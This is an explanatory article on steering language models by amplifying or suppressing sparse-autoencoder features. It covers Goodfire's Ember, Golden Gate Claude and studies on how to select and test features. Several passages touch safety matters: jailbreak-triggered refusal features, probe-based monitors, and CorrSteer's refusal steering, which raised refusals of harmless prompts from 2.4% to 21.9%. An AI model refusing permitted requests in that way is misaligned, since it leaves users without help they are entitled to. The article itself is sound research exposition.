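# Steering language models with sparse-autoencoder features: how commercial tools do it and how to test whether it works

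## What feature steering is and which products have offered it

Feature steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. Someone picks out a pattern inside the model, called a feature, that seems to stand for a concept, such as sarcasm or a particular city, and software strengthens or weakens that pattern as the model writes. This changes the intermediate results of the model's calculation but not the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, much smaller network that breaks the model's internal vectors into parts that people can often name.

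Feature steering comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. It was also a commercial product from late 2024 until early 2026. Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, ran a service where customers typed a steering query, a plain description of the behaviour they wanted, such as "be funny". A tool called Auto Steer then chose which features to adjust and by how much. Only experiments can show whether the steered model does what the query asked, and whether a one-line prompt would have worked just as well.

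### The residual stream and the trouble with single neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer of the model computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones only through these vectors, so if the model has detected by layer 19 that a user is angry, the vectors must encode that information for it to affect the reply.

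Finding it is difficult. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would match one concept, but most did not seem to. A standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cars and cats. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that there are far more concepts than neurons and any given input involves only a few concepts, so training stores each concept as a combination of neurons that overlaps with other combinations. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". This gains nothing with three neurons, which form only three pairs, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs.

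If that picture is right, a single neuron responds to a mix of unrelated concepts, and turning it up changes all of them at once, so you want to work with combinations of neurons instead. Goodfire built on this picture in its first public tool. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company's September 2024 write-up of that tool, describes the picture as largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models beyond the fact that SAEs seem to work.

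### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

An autoencoder is trained to rebuild its input from a middle layer. That layer is ordinarily narrow, but in a sparse autoencoder it is very wide, and a penalty during training keeps most of it at zero for any one input.

Call the residual-stream vector at some token $x$, and its length $d_{\text{model}}$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

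$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $h$ has $d_{\text{hidden}} = \alpha\, d_{\text{model}}$ entries, one per feature, where the designers choose the expansion factor $\alpha$, typically well above 1. The entry $h_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. It is zero if the feature is absent at this token, and larger the more strongly the feature is present.

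The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

The hat on $\hat{x}$ marks it as a reconstruction, $W_{dec}$ and $b_{dec}$ are again learned weights and offsets, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. This column is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes to the residual stream when it is active. The sum on the right is useful because it rewrites thousands of numbers that people can't interpret as a weighted sum of a few decoder directions, with nearly all the others given zero weight.

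Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that the designers tune. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every vector over many features. The first term keeps it from setting every activation to zero. A larger $\beta$ leads to fewer active features and worse reconstructions.

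This penalty is the same for two features at strength ½ as for one feature at strength 1, so the loss doesn't discourage near-duplicates. Goodfire often found "echo" features that fire on similar inputs. This matters for steering because a concept that seems to be controlled by one feature can be controlled by several.

Two numbers summarise how well the training went. $L_0$ is the average number of features that are not zero at a token. Fidelity compares how well the language model predicts text in three conditions:

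$$\text{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x) - l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x) - l(x)}$$

where $l$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $l_{SAE}$ is its loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and $l_{ablated}$ is its loss when zeros do. Despite the name, low is good on this formula. A value of 0 means that swapping in the reconstruction costs nothing, and 1 means that it does as much damage as wiping out the vector. The reconstruction is never perfect, and when Goodfire steers a model it adds the leftover error $x - \hat{x}$ back in unchanged.

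The choice of training text mattered a great deal. Goodfire trained its SAE on vectors collected while Llama 3 8B's chat version processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on web text also gave interesting features, but these carried over less well to chat. Goodfire guessed that many features that control the style of a reply fire on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which web text lacks. Broader mixtures of data gave more varied features, many of them easy to interpret, but these seemed much less useful for steering. Goodfire's researchers conjectured that features become interpretable earlier in training than they become useful for steering. They called this a qualitative impression, but if it is right, users who pick features by reading their descriptions may choose ones that steer poorly.

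### Where feature labels come from

An SAE produces numbered, unlabeled directions. To label each feature, Goodfire collected passages in which it was active, across the whole range of activation levels, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what the passages had in common. Goodfire used the answer as the label.

Goodfire then scored the labels. It gave a language model a label and two passages, and the task was to identify the passage in which the feature was active. The label's score was the share of correct answers. A harder version used four passages, one from the feature being tested and three from among the ten features with the most similar labels. Goodfire ran this version ten times per feature, and guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Goodfire reports that its labels were good enough to distinguish even similar features.

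These tests check whether a label fits the text that switches a feature on, but a customer who steers wants to know what the model will write when software forces the feature on. A label can fit the text without predicting that output. Goodfire acknowledged that it had trouble labelling many of the most influential features. Those often fire on punctuation or special tokens, where the model seems to store information about the context, and Claude would label them as being about punctuation. Goodfire suggested labelling features by their effects instead, by turning them up or off and watching the output.

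Features can also respond to more than their labels suggest. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, closer inspection in 2024 and 2025 showed that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic made steering famous with a demonstration in May 2024. On 21 May, it published a paper describing millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models. One feature became active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Two days later, the company put a version of the model online with that feature turned far up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives examples of how this version responded. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked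 for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say that it looked like the bridge.

Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden prompt to make the model play a bridge or retrained it, and described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change". That description fits the change to the vectors but not the effect on behaviour, because most replies started to mention the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The demo, which stayed up for 24 hours, was funny and left little doubt that a feature can cause behaviour, but it would not have satisfied a paying customer who wanted a model that knows a lot about San Francisco.

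### Goodfire's products, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire wanted to make feature steering usable for developers. On 25 September 2024 it released a research preview, a chat interface that ran Llama 3 8B with the SAE from its write-up. Users could see which features had contributed most to a reply and turn them up or down. Goodfire removed a large share of the harmful features before release.

Goodfire launched Ember around the end of the year as an API, a service that a customer's programs can call over the internet. It covered Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. In its launch announcement, Goodfire named Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, and two AI safety firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among the organisations already using it. The company acknowledged that finding the right features at the right strength was a challenge in a model as large as the 70B. To help with this, it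 offered Auto Steer, which turned a short prompt into a list of features and strengths. In a companion post, Goodfire offered a browsable map of the 70B model's features and promised additions that would make steering easier and more reliable.

Ember could also read features without changing them. In one example from the announcement, it checked for signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) and strengthened a refusal feature only when they appeared. In another, it classified financial news by sentiment using the activations of three features, with 75% accuracy. Feature reading has proved a more durable business than feature steering.

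On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released the SAEs for free on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. It announced the release in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE for the 8B model works at layer 19 and averages 91 active features per token, while the one for the 70B model works at layer 50 and averages 121. Goodfire checked them for steering by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate steered replies from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as "talk like a pirate", but the announcement doesn't include the ratings. The release matters more now because anyone can still download these SAEs and run steering experiments on them without Goodfire's service.

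Steering remained central to Goodfire's work for a while. When the company raised $50 million in April 2025, Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* described Ember as its core platform. Goodfire also extended steering to images with Paint With Ember. The company's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* presents it as a tool for making and editing images by directly changing a model's internal activations.

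Goodfire then changed direction. In February 2026 it published an essay on "intentional design", which set out a programme of using interpretability to guide how models train. In the same month it added a one-line update to the top of the 2024 write-up and of *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, the post that had made the commercial case for steering. In the update, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Deprecating software means withdrawing support for it, often as a step towards switching it off. Goodfire gave no reason in the update and did not mention Ember by name, but Ember was the SAE API.

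### What a user can steer today

Goodfire's current product is Silico, which appeared in spring 2026. The product page, Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model, and a workspace in which a team trains and debugs its own models. The listed uses are explaining predictions, running health checks on a model's internal representations, tracking down failures, improving behaviour and getting more out of less training data. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* reports that by late August 2026 Silico's tools included probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution (tracing a behaviour back to training examples). By then Silico cost $1,000 a month, including enough computing credit for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive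 Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

Silico users can probably still steer features, in the sense that a researcher can. The platform includes SAEs, Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises "targeted interventions", and Balsam mentions that a one-day internal hackathon on the platform produced steered protein designs. But Goodfire's public pages for Silico describe nothing like Ember's control, once the headline offer, which let a customer type a behaviour and get back a chat model that was supposed to have it. Silico may still have such a control, since marketing pages are weak evidence of what software can do.

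Balsam's remarks in the interview suggest that the omission is deliberate. "On some level, steering is cheating as a solution," he told the programme. He considers it excellent proof that a mechanism causes a behaviour, but he would rather train a model in which the mechanism works properly from the start. He also recalled that features in the old Ember demo often worked only within a narrow range of steering strengths, with no visible effect below it and gibberish above it.

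Anyone can now try steering on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, with funding from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and others. According to the site, it has hosted an interpretability API since March 2024, which seems to contradict Goodfire's description of Ember as the first such API. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, and the SAEs listed include Goodfire's own for Llama 3.3 70B.

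Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes a procedure in which the user picks a model, searches for features by their labels, sets each feature's strength with a slider (positive adds the feature, negative removes it) and sends a message. By default, the site shows the unsteered and steered models' replies side by side, which is the minimum comparison anyone should make before believing that a feature had an effect. Users can fix the random seed to reproduce an output, upload their own steering vectors, and send up to 240 steering requests an hour by API. Steering works only on models that Neuronpedia is running, which is a shorter list than the models it has data for. Users choose the features themselves, and the guide describes no counterpart to Auto Steer.

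Among companies, the closest thing to a successor is Clarity, from a startup called Guide Labs. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented it on 3 June as an invitation-only research preview. It is a chatbot that lets the user search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the result with the original reply. In their example, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" turned an answer about African fauna into one about fish. Clarity does not use an SAE. Its underlying model, described in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), had its concepts built in during training, so results for Clarity are little evidence about SAE steering, and vice versa. Plant and Guo write that a modified prompt can often do the same job as amplification, and they see a stronger case for suppression, where prompts are less reliable.

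### Probes, neurons and whether the SAE feature will last

Much of what Goodfire now advertises uses probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to detect one chosen thing, such as whether the model is making up a fact. It detects only what its labelled examples define, whereas an SAE finds features without labels. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* page lists monitors that run alongside a live model as one use, and AI Engineer describes a method that uses probe readings as the reward during further training. Goodfire claims on its home page that guiding training with interpretability cut one model's hallucinations by 58%, at about a ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using a language model as the judge. These figures concern changes made in training, so they aren't evidence for or against steering a finished model.

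Steering can also target things other than standard SAE features. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Balsam criticised the assumption that every concept is a single direction. Days of the week, for example, form something like a circle inside a model, and Goodfire has been working on an SAE variant that represents each feature with a small vector instead of a single number. He also described a puzzle where models said that someone who had had four drinks should drive because everyone else had had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron that tracked the number of drinks too weakly. Balsam said that turning the neuron up corrected the answer without off-target effects.

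That is steering with a plain neuron, which the theory behind SAEs suggested would have messy effects. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, argued in a blog post that the theory rests on a misreading of the evidence. He now thinks the car-and-cat neuron in Inception v1 detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main figures in *I Can See Everything*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but the excitement around it overdone. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research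 Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

Part of the case does not depend on Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. This removes one reason for preferring SAEs, though a sparse description does not by itself provide a reliable way to control the model. Researchers continue to train SAEs on new models, and Neuronpedia now has them for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

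## Choosing the features to change

An SAE has thousands of features, and a steering edit usually changes only a few of them. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to Ember, lists three ways to find them: search the labels by meaning, compare two sets of examples, or describe the behaviour and let Auto Steer choose. Judging by the public descriptions, all three start from the text that makes a feature fire. But the customer needs features that change what the model writes, and studies published since 2025 have found that these are often not the ones that fire on the relevant text.

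### Ember's three routes

Feature search matched the customer's words to the labels by meaning, so a search for "humorous" could turn up a feature labelled "jokes and wordplay". It was quick, and the customer could see why each feature came up, but the results depended on the quality of the labels. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* says that steering relies partly on good automatic labels. It also shows a cluster of features for finely distinguished types of behaviour, but says Goodfire had not yet verified that they have distinct effects. So a customer could get ten features with similar, plausible labels and no sign of which one worked. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an early independent test of Auto Steer, a language model chose three of the top ten features.

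Contrastive search replaced the labels with data. The customer supplied two datasets, say funny replies and plain ones, and Ember identified features by comparing them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of comparison:

$$C(f) = \text{freq}_{\text{task}}(f) - \text{freq}_{\text{neutral}}(f)$$

Here $\text{freq}_{\text{task}}(f)$ is the share of prompts for the task on which feature $f$ fires on at least one token, and $\text{freq}_{\text{neutral}}(f)$ is the same share for neutral prompts. The two sets should differ only in the behaviour. If all the funny examples are short and all the plain ones are long, the search will return features for length. People can build the sets by hand-tagging existing texts, or a language model can write the texts.

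Auto Steer needed only the steering query. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe four steps:

1. Write examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't.
2. Use the SAE to find features that separate the two groups.
3. Optimise the activation values of those features.
4. Return a short list of features, each with its value.

Goodfire confirms the outline, saying that the user describes what they want and the API selects features and adjusts their weights. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, adds that the API returned the result as an object called FeatureEdits. The contrasting examples in step 1 and the optimisation in step 3 are known only from the evaluators. *Mind the Coherence Gap* lists the same four steps, but Sprejer wrote that too, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both accounts cite Goodfire's developer documentation,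 so Goodfire may well have published the steps itself.

Neither account explains what step 3 optimised. If Auto Steer tuned the values until the steered replies became funnier, it tested what each feature does and could have set a useless one to zero. If it only matched the activation levels in the funny examples, nothing in the procedure tested whether the features cause funny replies.

### Why a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

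The SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, but steering bypasses the encoder and adds the decoder direction whether or not the concept is present. The effect depends on how later layers use that direction. A model has to represent many things about the text it has read that it shouldn't repeat in its output. For example, it may detect that the user has just made a joke and use that to choose a suitable reply, which may be serious.

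Here is an invented example. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first records that the text so far contains a joke, and the second pushes the next words towards a joke. The later layers turn them into a funniness score for the reply:

$$F = 0.1\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$$

Feature A has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1). You run a contrastive search on 100 funny replies and 100 plain ones, then raise each feature by 3.

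| Feature | Fires in funny replies | Fires in plain replies | Contrast | Change in F when raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: text contains a joke | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | +0.3 |
| B: about to make a joke | 45% | 15% | 0.30 | +6 |

The search ranks A first by a wide margin, but B moves the score twenty times as far. No amount of extra data on when A and B fire would correct the ranking, because the difference in effect comes from the coefficients 0.1 and 2 in the later layers. You can find them only by changing the vector and measuring the effect, or by calculating it.

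### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call the two kinds of feature input features and output features, and define a score for each. Both scores use a list $\ell$ of 20 tokens that represents what the feature is about. They get the list by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, which means treating that direction as if it were the model's final vector and taking the tokens it would make most likely. For one feature, the list starts with variants of "hair".

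For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and take the token in each where it fires most. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

This is the share of triggering tokens that also appear on the feature's list. A high value means the feature fires on the words it is about.

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while software raises the feature by ten times the largest activation that any feature has on that text. Let $\ell^*$ be the token from the list that the model then ranks highest, $p$ its probability, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

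$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A score near 1 means that raising the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next, and a score near 0 means that raising it barely changes their probabilities. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so you could check a shortlist of 300 features in half an hour.

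Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of two of Google's open models, for a total of 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those few tended to steer oddly. For example, a feature about "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

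The paper's two main examples show the difference. A layer-8 feature about the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising it moderately had no visible steering effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A layer-22 feature about hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

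Ember's conditional edits can use both input and output features. In an example from the *Quickstart*, software raises two joke features whenever the model talks like a pirate. Input features are enough to detect the pirate talk, but the joke features need to be output features because they have to make the model produce jokes.

To test whether output scores predict steering, Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens after each of 50 openings and counted how many were on the feature's list. Each text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with output scores of at least 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 still removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4 over that for all features. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output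 score and the count both use the feature's list of 20 tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better test because a separate model judges the text. The AxBench paper had found SAE steering weak. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,000 concept-feature pairs, with features taken from layers 20 and 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

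| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompt, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Within the same rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered rerun with AxBench's original figures. The rerun scored higher than those figures even without the filter, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. The gain is useful for a check that takes little compute, though prompting scored about twice as high. Because the benchmark assigns features to concepts in advance, filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The higher average would therefore not benefit a customer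 whose concept has no good output feature.

The output score suits concepts that show up as particular words, such as hair, but no list of 20 tokens captures "be diplomatic". This limitation may matter for Goodfire's two SAEs, which sit about 60% of the way through their models. In Gemma 2, features in the middle layers had low scores of both kinds. Such features may steer badly, or they may act through the later layers in ways a one-token test misses. Goodfire reports that steering works best with narrow, sparse SAEs around the middle of the model, which favours the second explanation.

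Choosing features from deeper layers isn't a safe rule. *Look Before You Steer* reports that at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of features needed a steering strength above the largest tested to respond, compared with 2.7% at layer 20.

### How often labels predict the effect

Two studies from early 2026 tested labeled features as a customer would encounter them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer models. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Anthropic studied, so the three researchers tried to replicate the main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. This approach assumes that different models learn similar features, so a failure on Llama is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's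 results on Claude.

Ronge and colleagues required an interpretable feature to fire reliably when its concept appears in the input, and required that changing the feature change the concept in the output. The input and output scores measure roughly these properties. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the steering was fragile, and its success depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features fired on unexpected text, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to choose from a list of labels. They concluded that the compelling demonstrations come from selected cases and that the method is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

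They also point out that researchers have to check labels and steering against each other. Anthropic used steering to confirm that its labels were right. But if steering is sensitive to layer and strength, a failed attempt doesn't show whether the label or the setting is wrong.

The second study avoided the problem of selected cases by sampling features at random. Jedryszek and Crook (*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, March 2026) trained an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and sampled 300 of its features. A language model labelled each feature. They steered each one on three prompts, always at the same strength, and GPT-5.1 compared how closely the steered and unsteered texts related to the label, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no difference. Only 57 of the 900 steered texts (6.3%) scored 4 or 5, which counted as success.

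The 6.3% is a share of texts, so it doesn't mean that 6.3% of the features work. Using a fixed strength probably makes the rate too low, because features need different strengths, and random variation in the text probably produces some false successes. Results from a 70-million-parameter model are also a poor guide to a model a thousand times larger. Still, a customer who picked a feature with a valid label from this SAE and steered with it once would usually not have got the effect they wanted.

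Label quality hardly predicted whether steering with a feature would work. Jedryszek and Crook scored each label by how well a second language model could use it to predict where the feature fires. The correlation between that score and steering success was 0.06, too weak to distinguish from zero.

To fix this, Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training the SAE. This left only 1,699 working features, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary SAE, and success rose to 13.0% (72 of 555 texts). The correlation with label quality rose to 0.14, which was statistically significant but still weak. The 13.0% rate covers only features with valid labels, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the new SAE had none. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8%. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, which is in line with Goodfire's preference for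 narrow SAEs.

### What a discovery score can and cannot tell you

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that no statistic will solve the problem if it uses only data on when features fire. Their October study covers contrasts, correlations, rank tests and linear probes, all of which describe how a feature's activation varies with behaviour on ordinary text.

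Ordinary prompts move the model's internal vector in only some directions. Two models could give the same output for every vector that the prompts produce but respond differently when steering pushes the vector in a new direction. Every discovery score would be the same for both models, so you can't use the scores to predict the effect of steering in that direction. In the study's data, nearly all of a typical steering edit pointed in directions in which the prompts hadn't moved the vector. This was almost inevitable, because each group had at most eleven prompts and these models' vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Larger samples would cover more directions.

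The proof allows for almost any model, though, while a user has one particular model and can open it. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the effect with gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each number in the vector changes. In the invented example above, it is (0.1, 2). If $H$ is the model's internal state on a prompt, $F$ the output of interest and $\Delta$ the planned edit, then the estimated effect is

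$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right]$$

The intervention attribution is the edit multiplied by the gradient, averaged over prompts. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation used to train models.

They tested it on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. They chose the features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on a separate 1,755. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and because the probe read only the last token, where many of the features never fire.

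In 28 comparisons across the four models, ranking features by gradient put the one with the largest steering effect first 16 times. Ranking by discovery score did so three times, and ranking by the size of the probe's coefficient did so once.

For example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that the discovery score ranked first barely changed that probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter the size of the first. Guo and colleagues chose this case as an illustration after seeing the overall results.

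The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. At a strength equal to a feature's maximum observed activation, it still predicted the direction of the steering effect nearly every time. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. The method also needs an output you can calculate, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". For "be funny", you would have to build one, such as the difference in log-probability between a funny reply and a plain one, and your choice of replies would partly determine what "funny" means.

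### Two attempts to select better

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) measures feature activations on the tokens the model generates instead of on the prompt. It correlates each feature's highest activation during a reply with whether the reply succeeded, for example by giving the right answer. It then takes the most correlated feature in each layer and sets its steering strength to its average activation in successful replies. An optional last step tests the chosen features on validation data and drops those that don't help.

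On Gemma 2 2B, the version without the last step raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning (training the model further) reached 55.8%. Random features lowered accuracy to 6.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because the model stopped giving usable answers. The choice of features therefore matters, but random features did so much damage here that beating them is an easy test.

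Validation gives stronger evidence. On questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model scored 59.5% without steering, 62.1% with one feature steered in each of 25 layers, and 66.0% with only the seven features that passed validation. So most of the features with the best correlations were useless or harmful for this task.

The results on refusing harmful requests are less clear. *CorrSteer* reports a headline improvement of 27.1% on HarmBench, a set of such requests, but its table of steering strengths shows the refusal rate rising 14 points at the default setting, from 46.4% to 60.4%. At that setting, the model also refused 21.9% of harmless prompts in another test, up from 2.4%. When a steered version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training was asked how to steal enriched uranium, it replied that it didn't know because it wasn't a nuclear physicist, and this counts as a refusal. Choosing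 features by their correlation with success picks up anything that goes along with success, including claims of ignorance.

The other attempt starts from feature splitting, the tendency of SAEs to divide one concept among several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, noticed that some of these similar features score high while others rank low, even if they would steer just as well. In one experiment they built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the 50 top-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the 100 top-ranked features.

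Liu and colleagues' method, NIFS, goes down the ranking and adds each feature along with its nearest neighbours, the features with the most similar directions, until it reaches a fixed total. Less similar neighbours get less weight. Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four existing selection scores on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, and used three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxic language.

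NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 points and 1.4 on average, though many of the smaller gains were not statistically significant. The choice of score mattered more. For sentiment on Llama 2, the best of the four scores reached 65.6% before NIFS and the worst 45.1%. On Gemma 2, the score that had been best on Llama 2 came last for the same task. A neighbour search can recover features that a good ranking has missed, but you still have to find out which ranking is good for your model and task.

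### Checks before using a feature

Label search and contrastive search are still useful because they cut thousands of features down to a list short enough to test. The tests below take little work compared with the trouble a bad feature would cause in a product.

1. **Read the text that activates the feature.** Include weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and look for unrelated text. A feature labelled "coffee" that also fires on coffins needs another look before you rely on it for coffee.

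2. **Steer with the feature and see whether anything changes.** *Look Before You Steer* keeps the 300 features with the highest contrast, holds each one at a fixed reference strength on prompts that played no part in the selection, and adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. This sum runs from 0 to 2, and the method discards features below 0.01. That is a very low bar, so passing it shows only that the feature does something.

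3. **See what changes.** Look at which tokens became more likely, or calculate the output score. If you can write the wanted behaviour as a number, the gradient will rank the whole list at once. For styles such as "diplomatic", skip the token tests and read complete replies.

4. **Compare it with a random direction of the same size.** Any large enough push changes the output, and some of those changes will look like success. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) crosses three conditions (the feature alone, a set of features together, and a matched random direction) with a range of strengths, and checks at each point that the text is still coherent. If the random direction makes the replies funnier too, the feature deserves no credit.

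5. **Test features alone and together.** A feature can fail alone because others compensate for it, so the same protocol also steers the set as a whole. Then remove the features one at a time and keep only those whose removal makes the result worse. On BBQ, a similar pruning step left seven features out of 25.

6. **Confirm the choice on new prompts.** If you try 50 features on the same 20 prompts, the winner will look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Use one set of prompts to choose and another to measure, and include the kinds of conversation that your users will actually have.

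## Applying the change and setting its strength

The right strength for a feature that passes these checks depends on how the software changes the vector, at which layer, and on which tokens.

### Adding and clamping

Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at one token and $d$ the decoder direction of the chosen feature. The simplest edit adds a multiple of that direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. It is the same at every token, however active the feature already is.

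The other basic edit, clamping, sets the feature's activation to a fixed value. Suppose the SAE's encoder gives the feature an activation of $z$ at this token, so that it contributes $zd$ to the reconstruction. Clamping takes out $zd$, puts in $\alpha d$ and keeps everything else, including the reconstruction error:

$$x' = x - zd + \alpha d = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

If the software dropped the error, the edit would alter the model's output even when $\alpha = z$ and nothing should change.

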